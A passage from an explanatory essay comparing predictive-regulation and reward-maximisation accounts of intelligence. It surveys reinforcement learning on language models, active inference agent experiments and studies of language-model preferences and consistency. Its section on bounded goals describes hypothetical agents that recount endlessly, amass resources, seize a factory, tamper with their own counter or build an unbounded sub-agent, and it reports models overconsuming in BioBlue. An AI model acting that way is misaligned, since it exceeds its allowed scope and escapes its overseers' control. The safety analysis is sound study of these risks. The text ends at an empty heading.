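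Mathematics gives a reason to expect something like this. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. The best policy under that penalty follows Ortega and Braun's formula for an agent penalised for processing information, with the pretrained model as the default. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, other answers have a reward of 0, and β is 3, the right answer's probability rises to 0.69. The formula cannot raise the probability of an answer to which the pretrained model gives zero probability.

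One of the two kinds of reply to Yue and colleagues was that many attempts make lucky guesses likely. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random has a 23% chance of finding it in 256 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that models trained with reinforcement learning then kept their advantage even with many attempts. Yue's group had checked some difficult problems by hand and found valid reasoning from the pretrained models, so guessing probably explains only part of their result.

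The other reply was that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on pairs of operations to teach it to combine them, and afterwards it could combine more than two. Training the model to predict the text of correct solutions instead did not have this effect.

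The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a pretrained model gets each step right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. But it solves two-step problems a quarter of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If reinforcement learning on short problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it completes the 20-step proof 36% of the time. The training could be said to have made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, or to have added the ability to finish long proofs. Both descriptions are true, but the second matters more to someone who needs the proof.

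Some of the gain also comes from longer thinking. Anson Ho and Arden Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model and attributed about half of the improvement to its extra reasoning and half to better answers without it. But length may account for more than half, because the newer model's written working was about twice as long even with its hidden reasoning switched off. The ability to use a long chain of thought is still a gain, and low perplexity alone did not produce it.

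The mathematical results of 2026 make the older finding less important for the strongest systems. Pretraining texts could not have contained complete solutions to problems that were still open, so the models did more than repeat known proofs. These results don't show whether pretraining or later training made the difference. Pachocki emphasises better pretraining, whereas Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also say it is unclear how far later training can go without better pretraining. Repeating Yue's test on a frontier model, with and without its reinforcement learning, would help to settle this.

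Reward alone could hardly have trained a language model from scratch. In chess, two programs that move at random will sometimes produce a winner, so AlphaZero could start with no human games. A network that picks at random from 100,000 tokens has one chance in 10^50 of producing a particular ten-token answer, so it would practically never receive the reward it needed to learn. Prediction also gives feedback on every token. At a log-perplexity of 0.76 nats per token, a text of 10,000 tokens carries about 11,000 bits of surprisal, while a right-or-wrong verdict on an attempt of the same length carries at most one bit. Most of those 11,000 bits may be useless detail, but the difference is large enough to explain why developers start with prediction.

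### From training to nature

Pretraining optimises an objective, since the training program searches for the network settings that make the loss as low as possible. Its success therefore doesn't by itself support the regulation account, even though pretraining reduces uncertainty and produces broad ability. One could also call the log-probability of each token a reward, as in SMiRL, which rewarded familiar states. The second stage can include a penalty for departing from the pretrained model's predictions. Both stages use an optimiser, and the labels "prediction" and "reward" describe what developers measure.

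Predicting text also involves no survival bounds. The network doesn't have to keep anything inside it within a range to go on existing, and a bad prediction only changes its weights. During pretraining it also can't affect which text it gets or what word comes next, so the dark-room problem doesn't arise. Pretraining is all measurement and no control, in the terms Touchette and Lloyd used for controllers. It provides very good evidence that learning to predict builds general ability, but it doesn't test whether organisms predict in order to stay within bounds.

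Reinforcement learning gives the optimisation account only limited support. The rewards are usually narrow and have a maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, and they work only because the network has already learned so much from text. This dependence on earlier learning is a problem for the claim that reward alone is enough. Sutton replies that pursuing reward leads an agent to build a model of its world. That may be true, but current language models are not evidence for it, because their developers trained them to predict text before training them with rewards.

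The training objective also doesn't determine how a network works. A network trained only to predict may have to model planning to predict what planners write, and training on reward may produce a network that follows habits.

### Are language models missing something that animals have?

Poth and colleagues define biological intelligence as accurate prediction in the service of control, but they argue that language models, though trained to predict the next token, have only the abstract half of intelligence. The other half is what they call "re-concretisation", in which animals apply a general lesson to a new situation by filling in the details through their senses and movements. For example, a ballet dancer who takes up salsa can draw on a trained sense of balance and timing. A language model cannot feel a partner's lead, although it may describe the steps correctly.

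They support this by pointing to several differences between language models and brains. A language model's accuracy depends on a fixed set of training data. It produces an output for each input and is then inactive, whereas a brain is always interacting with its surroundings. Energy use does not constrain how the model reduces its errors. The model also tends to lose detail when it averages over many subjects, and they take the popularity of networks divided into specialised parts as a sign of this problem.

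Current systems have weakened some of these points more than others. Models no longer learn only from a fixed collection of text, because they are also trained by reinforcement learning in thousands of simulated tasks. Models that work as agents run a program, read the error message and try again, which is a form of feedback control. Software engineering also requires precision, since one wrong character can stop a program from running, so the claim that models gain generality by losing precision now looks too strong. Dividing a network into specialised parts also saves computation, so developers have a reason to do it even if no details are at risk.

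The point about inertness still holds in an important sense. An agent may work for hours, but it usually starts because someone gave it a task, and its network normally stays the same while it works. Energy constrains the companies, which pay for every token and can train models to use less by rewarding short answers, but wasting energy doesn't starve a model as it can an animal. The salsa example also still applies to text-only models. Poth and colleagues mention versions that control robots, but object that these still process sensory input in a static way.

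These differences between language models and animals are real, but they have not prevented language models from reasoning in new situations. A system with no body to regulate has now solved some open problems in mathematics, which are novel and require precise steps, and where a false generalisation leads to failure. This does not refute Poth and colleagues' thesis about biological intelligence, but it counts against the claim that all intelligence is regulation, unless "regulation" includes reducing any error at all, a definition that also covers every optimiser.

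## How do agents built on the two accounts compare?

Language models are a poor test of the two accounts because nearly all the best ones learned from both prediction and reward. Smaller agents allow cleaner comparisons if they differ only in the feature under test. Suppose two robots have to find a charger in an unfamiliar building. One uses active inference, choosing actions that minimise expected free energy, and the other maximises reward. If only the active inference robot has a floor plan, it will probably win, but because of the floor plan. Extra computing power or practice would confound the comparison in the same way. So would a difference in what the robots know about the goal, which is easier to overlook. A preference distribution may specify room 12 as the goal from the start, whereas a reward learner may have to reach room 12 before it learns that the reward is there.

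### How much is information worth?

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) gives a theoretical comparison of an active inference agent and a reinforcement learner called Bayes-UCBVI, with nearly everything else held equal. Both agents group the world's states in the same way, have the same beliefs about what each action does, and estimate rewards from the same data. Each adds a bonus to actions it is unsure about. The active inference agent's bonus is information gain, while Bayes-UCBVI's is a safety margin large enough to cover the amount by which it may have underestimated an action. Kandemir and Çelikok compare the agents by regret, the total reward an agent loses relative to the best possible behaviour.

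Suppose a button always gives a reward of 0.5, and a lever gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Two agents know the button's reward but not the lever's probability. Each tries the lever ten times and is rewarded only four times. (A result this bad or worse happens about one time in six.) Each now estimates the lever's average reward at 0.4, with a standard error of 0.155. The first agent adds a margin of two standard errors, which raises the lever's score to 0.71, so it tries the lever again. The second agent instead adds the information it expects from another pull, which is only about 0.05 nats. If a nat counts as one unit of reward, the lever scores 0.45 and this agent chooses the button. It then presses the button for ever, because it gets no new data on the lever that could correct its estimate. It loses 0.1 per turn on average, so its regret is 100 after 1,000 turns and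 1,000 after 10,000.

Information gain shrinks too fast. After N visits it is roughly proportional to 1/N, while a safe margin is proportional to 1/√N. With 100 times as many visits, the margin falls to a tenth and the information gain to a hundredth. A larger fixed weight on information only postpones the problem. For any such weight, Kandemir and Çelikok construct a four-state world in which the agent has at least a 1 in 24 chance of permanently giving up the best action.

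That proof covers agents that always take the action with the highest score. Many active inference agents instead choose at random, with better actions more likely. They keep taking worse actions as well as the best one, so their regret also grows in proportion to time. Expected free energy can cause a further loss through its entropy term, which makes active inference a convex decision process. This term can attract an agent to unpredictable outcomes even when the agent already knows exactly how the world works.

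Taking the square root of the information gain fixes the main fault. If two beliefs differ by a KL divergence of D nats, their forecasts of an average payoff can differ by at most √(D/2) times the range of possible payoffs. For the lever, the range is 1 and D is about 0.05, so the limit is about 0.16, close to the standard error. Kandemir and Çelikok's "calibrated" agent uses this square root, multiplied by the range of future values and a factor that grows very slowly. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of time, so 100 times as many turns lead to about ten times the regret.

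The repaired agent still has no advantage when the goal is fixed. Its guarantee is weaker than Bayes-UCBVI's, by a factor of up to 10 if an action can lead to 100 different states. This is because information gain covers everything that might happen next, including details irrelevant to the goal, whereas Bayes-UCBVI's margin covers only the error in the value it needs.

### Goals chosen after seeing the data

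The extra coverage becomes useful when the goal depends on what the agent has already observed. Suppose someone rolls a fair die 60 times, and the six faces come up 14, 12, 11, 9, 8 and 6 times. If the goal is to roll one of three faces named in advance, the agent's estimate of its chances will probably be close to the true 50%. But if someone picks the three rarest faces as the goal after seeing the counts, the agent estimates 23/60, or 38%. A safety margin designed for a fixed goal may then be too small, and the agent may give up an action that is better than it estimates.

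Kandemir and Çelikok prove that Bayes-UCBVI can get stuck in this way, with regret that grows almost in proportion to time. The calibrated active inference agent avoids this because its margin is safe for every goal at once. They point out that goals of this kind arise when an agent sets its own goals, as a homeostatic agent does when its set points adapt to its experience. A mathematician who chooses the next problem based on what the last one revealed is in a similar position, so the result supports the regulation account in the kind of case where a fixed reward seemed least natural.

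But the advantage is narrower than it sounds. Reinforcement learning already has margins that are safe for every goal, and the calibrated agent's margin is about the same size. An agent can also do better by treating past goals as evidence about the world, which standard active inference does not do. On Kandemir and Çelikok's hardest problems with 10,000 states, changes in the goal multiply regret by about 100 for agents that ignore past goals, but by only about 10 for the best possible agent.

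Curiosity can also mislead an agent that has to learn which states to treat as alike. Kandemir and Çelikok describe a case in which an active inference agent keeps choosing a worse action because that action produces many different observations. They find that it works better to judge a grouping of states by how well it predicts value than by how well it predicts observations.

### An agent that only moved down

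These results assume that the agent can calculate its information gain. Agents that work from images have to approximate it with neural networks, and the approximation can have the opposite effect to the one intended. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues built two agents that were identical except for an information term in one agent's objective. Each had to move a shape to the correct corner at the bottom of an image. The agent earned more the closer the shape was to that corner when it crossed the bottom edge, nothing if it crossed in the middle, and −1 if it had not crossed within 50 moves.

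After 500,000 rounds of training, the reward maximiser scored 0.99 and the active inference agent −0.02. The active inference agent moved the shape down nearly every time, which gave an average reward of zero because shapes appeared equally often on the left and right of the image.

In the approximation, the agent's score improved when its forecast of the next hidden state agreed with what it then inferred from the image. The term therefore discouraged surprise instead of rewarding information. The agent fell into a version of the dark-room problem, because the easiest way to improve its score was to repeat one action and become very good at predicting the result. When the researchers took an agent that had trained on reward alone for 200,000 rounds and added just 1% of the term to its objective, the reward it collected fell sharply. When they multiplied the reward by 5,000, which made the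 term negligible, and enlarged the network that predicts value, the two kinds of agent scored 0.97 and 0.96.

This is the best-controlled of the experiments, but it tests only an approximation of expected free energy. Expected free energy itself favours observations that change the agent's beliefs. Champion and colleagues consider it an open question which formula is right for deep networks. They also note that an earlier deep active inference agent, built by Zafeirios Fountas and others in 2020, does solve the task.

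### AXIOM and its rivals

Active inference did much better in *AXIOM* (2025), in which researchers at the company VERSES and several universities tested an agent on ten simple video games. The agent learned each game from pixels in only 10,000 steps. The researchers compared it with two reinforcement learners that need relatively little data: BBF, which learns the value of actions directly, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world and uses it to improve its play. The table gives the total reward over the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

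| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

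AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and lost to both in Cross and Drive. The paper says AXIOM at least matched its rivals in every game, but this is inconsistent with its own figures. In the games where the rivals did no better than random play, the researchers confirmed that the rivals improve with more practice, so the test mainly measures how fast an agent learns.

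AXIOM also started with more knowledge. Its model assumes that an image consists of objects with a position, a colour and a shape, that a few simple rules describe how objects move, and that an object's behaviour can depend on the nearest other object. The games suit these assumptions well because the same team designed them, with single-coloured objects that follow smooth paths and occasionally interact. BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn such regularities during training. The researchers acknowledge that they built this knowledge in and hope later versions will learn it from data.

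The comparison of computing requirements was more mixed. AXIOM's model had at most 1.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. AXIOM took 270 to 550 milliseconds per step to learn and plan, while BBF took 135 and DreamerV3 took about 1,040.

The most relevant comparison for the two accounts is in the last column of the table, which shows the agent without the information term. This version keeps its model of objects but plans only for reward, and it scored higher than the full agent in eight of the ten games. Several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the improvement in Cross, from −68 to −7, is not. The term seems to have helped in Bounce, but in games such as Gold it drew the agent towards informative states where it lost points. AXIOM's success is therefore good evidence for giving an agent the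 right kind of model, but not for making it value information for its own sake.

### Active inference without an information bonus

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) write that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning. Their agent builds on distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of total rewards an action might bring instead of only the average. They add a compressed internal representation that groups similar situations, and derive the training objective from active inference.

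The team tested the agent on 19 simulated robot tasks and included a control that lacked only the active inference part. Ranked by final score, where 1 is best, the full agent averaged 1.6 and the control 2.0 in seven tasks with soft robots, 1.5 and 2.6 in seven tasks with other simulated bodies, and 2.0 and 3.8 in five tasks where the agent saw only images. The full agent needed about 12% more computing time. Ranks don't show how far apart the scores were, but the control makes this a fairer test than AXIOM's.

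The compression seems to explain much of the gain. In one grid world, the agent saw two coordinates, but only a single combination of them mattered. The agent still reached the best square at distances where the other agents failed. When the world could not be simplified this way, it did about as well as ordinary distributional learning.

Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no explicit expected free energy and no separate bonus for information. It learns to maximise expected reward and explores partly through random noise in its actions. Active inference was useful for deriving the algorithm, but someone who saw only the finished program could reasonably call it a reward maximiser.

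### Who chooses the preferences?

An active inference agent also needs a preference distribution, and the designer's choice of distribution can matter as much as the algorithm. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) compared four ways of setting this distribution for agents in a grid of nine squares. The agents could see which square they were in but had to learn what their moves did. They had four moves to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, and only six of the 256 possible plans succeed.

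The preferences were either "hard", with nearly all the probability on one square, or "soft", with some probability on nearby squares. Some agents had the same preferences at every step, while others had an intermediate goal for each step. Ten agents of each kind played 200 rounds. All ten agents with hard intermediate goals succeeded in every round from the eighth onwards. Those with soft intermediate goals learned more slowly and still failed occasionally. The success rates of agents without intermediate goals fell sharply around round 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most rounds. But these agents found all six routes and learned more about the grid, so they might cope better if something blocked one route.

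The fall around round 50 reveals that one part of the agent's score can favour a plan with an unknown outcome over one that is certain to reach the goal. This part measures how far the agent's forecast is from its preferences, so lower is better. Suppose the preferences give the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A plan that is certain to reach the goal on the fourth move spends the first three moves in other squares. Each of those moves adds 4.61 and the goal adds 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where a plan leads, it gives every square a probability of 1/9, which adds 1.91 per move and only 7.6 over four moves. Intermediate goals solve the problem because the successful plan then matches the preferences at every move and scores only 0.3.

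Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution is effectively the same as designing a reward function. A hard goal is like a reward that comes only at the end, a soft goal is like a reward for getting closer, and intermediate goals are like the extra rewards that reinforcement learning researchers add to guide an agent. Soft goals may therefore have the weakness that Lehman and Stanley found in rewarding closeness to a maze's exit. In larger tasks, researchers often don't design preferences by hand, and instead make the agent prefer to observe the reward that the environment already provides, as in AXIOM.

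The agents with intermediate goals had effectively been given the solution. If one of them beat a reward learner that had to discover the goal, that would be very little evidence of which account is better.

### Giving machines needs

Another approach is to tie the agent's goal to something that affects how the agent itself works. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried this in *Need is All You Need* with a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The digits it processed affected its ability to learn by raising or lowering its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example.

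The researchers then changed the labels that went with the images over time, so that pictures of a 3 might come to be labelled "eight". The network with needs adapted better than networks without them, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. It also did better when the speed of change varied. The result supports the idea that self-regulation helps in an unstable world. But an engineer could program an ordinary network to learn faster whenever its errors increase, so the benefit may come from an adjustable learning rate rather than from having needs.

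Newer agents have simulated bodies. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents earn reward by bringing their internal state closer to a set point, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. An agent in poor condition also finds it harder to look after itself. A robot that slows down as its battery empties has the same problem, because it takes longest to reach the charger when it most needs to recharge. Such a robot should recharge early, even if its reward doesn't specify a minimum charge. Some agents in the study can also sense a partner's internal state.

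*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews an agent made up of several learners, each responsible for one need, that compete to choose the next action. The researchers who built it report that this division helps the agent explore and adapt when its world changes, which fits the argument by Vamplew and colleagues for keeping objectives separate. *Interoceptive machine framework* proposes that an agent's estimate of its own state should both provide its reward and control how it learns, though this is an untested concept.

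Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, so experiments with them can show that regulating a body is a useful goal for a learner, but not that regulation can replace reward. To test the goal itself, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same vulnerable body and learning method, then reward one for staying near its set points and the other only for completing tasks. If the regulating copy completed more tasks in unfamiliar conditions, the regulation account would have a clear practical advantage.

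### The difference in scale

All of these tests are small by current standards. The agents in the nine-square grid took at most 1,000 steps each, and AXIOM took 10,000 per game. AXIOM's developers list Atari games and Minecraft as future goals, and DreamerV3 already plays both. Training was far larger in scale for AdA, with its 25 billion tasks, and for today's language models.

Kandemir and Çelikok used several language models throughout their project, including Claude Opus 5.5. They report that AI agents found the counterexamples behind their proofs that regret must grow, after long exchanges in which the two researchers made many of the strategic decisions. Systems trained on prediction and reward therefore helped produce original mathematics about active inference, while the active inference agents in these tests played simple games and moved simulated robots.

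Language models have had vastly more data and computing power than any agent in these tests, so their lead doesn't show which account would do better on equal terms. For a fairer comparison, researchers could train two copies of the same pretrained language model on the same problems with the same computing power. One would be rewarded only for solving problems, and the other would also receive a calibrated bonus for information. Any lasting difference between them would then be due to the bonus.

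## Does a bounded goal keep behaviour bounded?

Some researchers favour bounded goals because they think such goals would make AI systems safer. A system that tries to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, whereas one whose goal is exactly 1,000 seems to have a reason to stop. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) bases this hope on biology. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of reward, eating too much is bad for an animal by the same standard that makes eating good when it is hungry. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also want agents to have several objectives, with diminishing returns on each, so that a moderate result on all of them counts for more than an extreme result on one.

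### Counting the paperclips again

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a limited goal can still lead to unlimited activity. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter, summarises the argument with an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Even once the agent seems to have them, it always gains more by making surer of this than by doing nothing.

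Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if a box contains exactly 1,000 paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has counted them and is 99.9% sure there are 1,000. A recount would catch nine out of ten remaining errors, which the agent could then fix by adding or removing paperclips, so recounting raises its expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9999. A second recount of the same quality raises it to 0.99999. Each gain is a tenth of the one before but never zero, so an agent that has nothing else to do and loses nothing by recounting never stops.

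The number of paperclips, the utility and the agent's confidence all have limits here, but the agent can keep getting closer to full confidence without ever reaching it. Its uncertainty about whether the number is right falls from 0.0114 bits to 0.0015 and then to 0.0002. The agent is reducing uncertainty about whether it is within its bounds, as the regulation account describes, and this has become an open-ended task. Widening the target to any number from 900 to 1,100 doesn't help much, because the agent starts out more confident but still can't be certain.

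The later checks may also need far more resources than the first. Once the agent has ruled out ordinary miscounting, it could still be wrong because of a faulty camera, a corrupted memory or a thief. Better cameras, spare computers and guards would each reduce that risk a little. Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for this kind of failure, in which the agent turns most of the available resources into equipment for a modest goal.

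A thermostat avoids the problem because it responds to its sensor's reading without checking whether the reading is accurate. A designer could copy this by giving the agent the goal "the counter reads 1,000". The agent would then have no reason to check the box, but it could reach its goal by tampering with the counter. It might also guard the counter if it cares about future readings and can plan ahead.

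A bounded goal still discourages reckless gambles, much more than it discourages persistence. Suppose a plan to seize a steelworks has a 1% chance of producing a billion paperclips and a 99% chance of losing the ones the agent has. An agent that wants as many as possible expects 10 million from the plan, so it goes ahead. An agent that wants exactly 1,000, and is already 99.9% sure it has them, refuses. No plan can raise its chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points, so it would reject any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of ruining its result. This protection is weakest for a very capable agent, which may find drastic plans that carry almost no risk to its paperclips.

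Having several objectives helps in a similar way. A robot with a half-empty battery gains more by charging it than by recounting the paperclips. When all its needs are met, though, a tiny gain from recounting may be the largest available. A deadline is more effective, since nothing the agent does after six o'clock can change whether the box held 1,000 paperclips at six. But many useful goals, such as keeping a hospital supplied, have no final deadline.

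### Stopping when the result is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* similarly suggests letting an agent settle for, say, 89% to 95% certainty. If the paperclip agent needed only 99.5% certainty, it would stop after its first count.

The threshold determines when the agent stops but not how it gets there. Counting by hand, hiring an auditor and seizing the factory might all give more than 99.5% certainty, which makes them equally good under the rule. Simon's satisficers are usually safe because people tend to consider easy and familiar options first. A machine that searches in a different order might consider the factory plan first. It might also build a second agent that maximises the probability of having 1,000 paperclips, since that would also meet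 the threshold.

### Charging for effort

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for each action. If the penalty is 0.0001, the first recount is worth doing because it gains 0.0009, but the second gains only 0.00009, so the agent stops at 99.99%.

The penalty for effort has to cover everything the agent causes, which is hard to arrange. Suppose the agent can write a program to recount on its behalf, with a penalty of 0.00005 for writing it and none for the program's own effort. The agent runs the program because removing nearly all the remaining doubt could add almost 0.0001. The agent does very little work itself, but the recounting continues without limit. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes a fixed energy allowance for all activity under the agent's control, but leaves open how to measure it.

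If the penalty for effort is too low, the agent may still do far too much, and if it is too high, the agent may not make the paperclips at all. To set it, a designer has to know roughly how much effort the task deserves, which is difficult for a task that nobody has done before.

### Choosing from reasonable actions

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a third remedy, an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a set of possible actions and how likely each one is, such as the things office clerks might do if asked for 1,000 paperclips. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones whose probabilities add up to 1%, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

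A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of actions makes each of them 100 times as probable as before and never takes the others. If one clerk in a million would do something disastrous, the quantilizer does it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. A maximiser would always take the disastrous action if that action had the highest expected utility. The quantilizer's limit holds even if its utility function is badly wrong. Ortega and Braun's formula for costly thinking also keeps an agent near its default behaviour, but it multiplies an action's probability by an amount that grows with the action's utility. An error that gives a disastrous action an enormous utility can therefore make that action almost certain.

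A language model trained to predict human text could supply the starting probabilities. If a developer draws 100 answers from the model and keeps the best, any particular answer is at most 100 times as likely to be kept as it is to appear in a single draw.

The guarantee applies to one decision at a time. After 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The starting set also limits what the agent can achieve. If only one clerk in a billion would think of a brilliant new design, the quantilizer has at most a one in 10 million chance of using it on each attempt. Keeping a smaller share of the actions makes good ideas more likely, but it weakens the guarantee to the same extent. This limit on risk and originality may suit ordinary office work very well, but it suits research much less, because the most valuable ideas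 there are those that hardly anyone would have had.

### Language models with two needs

The paperclip agent is an ideal maximiser, but real systems may leave their bounds for simpler reasons. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple balancing tasks. Each model played each task ten times for 100 steps. At every step it received the current state, its separate rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

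| Task | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable food | Harvest steadily without running down the stock | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One need | Keep a variable near its target | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent variables near their targets | Both models sometimes drove one variable far above its target |
| Two stores | Divide up to 10 units per step, with diminishing returns | Both models tended to fill one store and neglect the other |

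The failures often began after a period of sensible play. In one run with two needs, GPT-4o mini ate 15 units of the second resource at step 31, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. By step 99 it was eating 325 units, and the variable it was meant to keep at 100 was 10,984 above that target. It gained 325 points for eating at that step and lost about 110,000 for the excess. In a run with two stores, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all 10 into the first store every time. The stores ended at 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units earned 0.9 points in the first store, when they would have earned 6.3 in the second. A hint that balance was beneficial improved performance on this task but did not prevent all the failures.

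Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these patterns resemble runaway optimisers. The resemblance is only partial, because the models were forgoing reward. The supply of food was unlimited, so a system maximising consumption would have requested millions of units at once instead of adding five at a time.

*BioBlue* also suggests self-imitation as a possible cause, which explains the steady increases better. A language model has learned to continue text, and the most natural continuation of "15, 20, 25, 30" is 35. In one run of the food task, GPT-4o mini repeated the harvests 2, 3, 4 until the end, although the stock was full and could have supported a harvest of 5 at every step. That cycle does not maximise anything, but it is very easy to predict. On this explanation, the models left their bounds because they were predicting their own behaviour instead of regulating the variable. This resembles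 the dark-room problem, with a familiar pattern of actions in place of a familiar room.

Self-imitation doesn't explain everything, because the models also saw their own history in the task with one need and mostly succeeded there. Perhaps the second need makes the task hard enough that copying past actions becomes easier than following the instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider other causes, including a habit of maximising learned in training and a tendency to add rewards together in a way that favours extremes. Hiding the history would help separate these explanations, since the models need only the current state to play well. If the runaway eating then stopped, copying would be the likely cause.

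The tasks were not purely bounded, because the models earned a point for every unit they ate as well as being penalised for excess. Some of the overeating may have been a response to that reward. *BioBlue* gives examples of the failures but doesn't report how often each occurred, and both models it tested are far behind current systems. The experiment is good evidence that a model can understand a bounded goal and still fail to keep to it, but weak evidence about how often a current model would do so.

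### Do capable models have consistent preferences?

The recounting argument applies to agents that consistently maximise expected utility. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are becoming more like such agents. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model has a preference cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which no utility function can represent. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced them in less than 1%.

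Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as the utility theorem requires. When a question had no fixed list of answers, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these were mostly statements about hypothetical outcomes, so they had no consequences for the models.

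Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 newer models start work on whatever they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles. Some of this trend came from weaker models that tended to favour either the first or the second option listed. Without the most biased models, the trend weakened somewhat for ordinary questions and was no longer statistically significant for professional tasks.

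The models also preferred the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. A model with this preference seems unlikely to recount paperclips for ever, unless it can give the job to another program.

Consistent choices don't show that a model works towards what it chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. If the models were maximising these utilities, they should have written better when they liked the outcome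 more.

The models did not write clearly better entries when winning promised a more desirable outcome. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the entry written for the more desirable one 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. The models were able to do better, since telling them how important it was to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. Consequences did affect their work when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries beat entries with no promised outcome only 40.5% of the time. Training against harmful requests could explain that effect without any general drive to bring about preferred outcomes.

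A model that diagnoses an illness whenever it puts the probability above 10% acts as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a false alarm. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred such ratios from models' medical decisions. They also asked the models for their probabilities, because decisions alone don't separate beliefs from values. The models were substantially but not perfectly consistent, but they were poor at describing the ratios their decisions implied and at adopting different ones on request.

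### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency in a different way, by asking whether a model makes the same mistake each time. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct result, and variance is how much the results vary around their average. Suppose two machines should each put 1,000 paperclips in a box. One always puts in 1,010, so its squared error of 100 is all bias. The other puts in 990 or 1,010 equally often, so its average is correct and its squared error of 100 is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first machine and 1 for the second.

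Researchers ran models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini many times on the same science questions, coding problems and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, or inconsistency between runs. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this result, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. Variance again accounted for a larger share of the error in the longer answers, though accuracy differed little. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, since a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

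The effect of size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

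*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, doesn't measure the total amount of error. If a model's squared bias falls from 60 to 1 and its variance from 40 to 9, its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 90%, even though its results are much more consistent. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. This objection seems right, because the measure describes only the failures that remain, and a model that rarely fails could still pursue a goal effectively. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* adds that the experiments don't rule out other explanations of the main result.

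### Why both findings can be true

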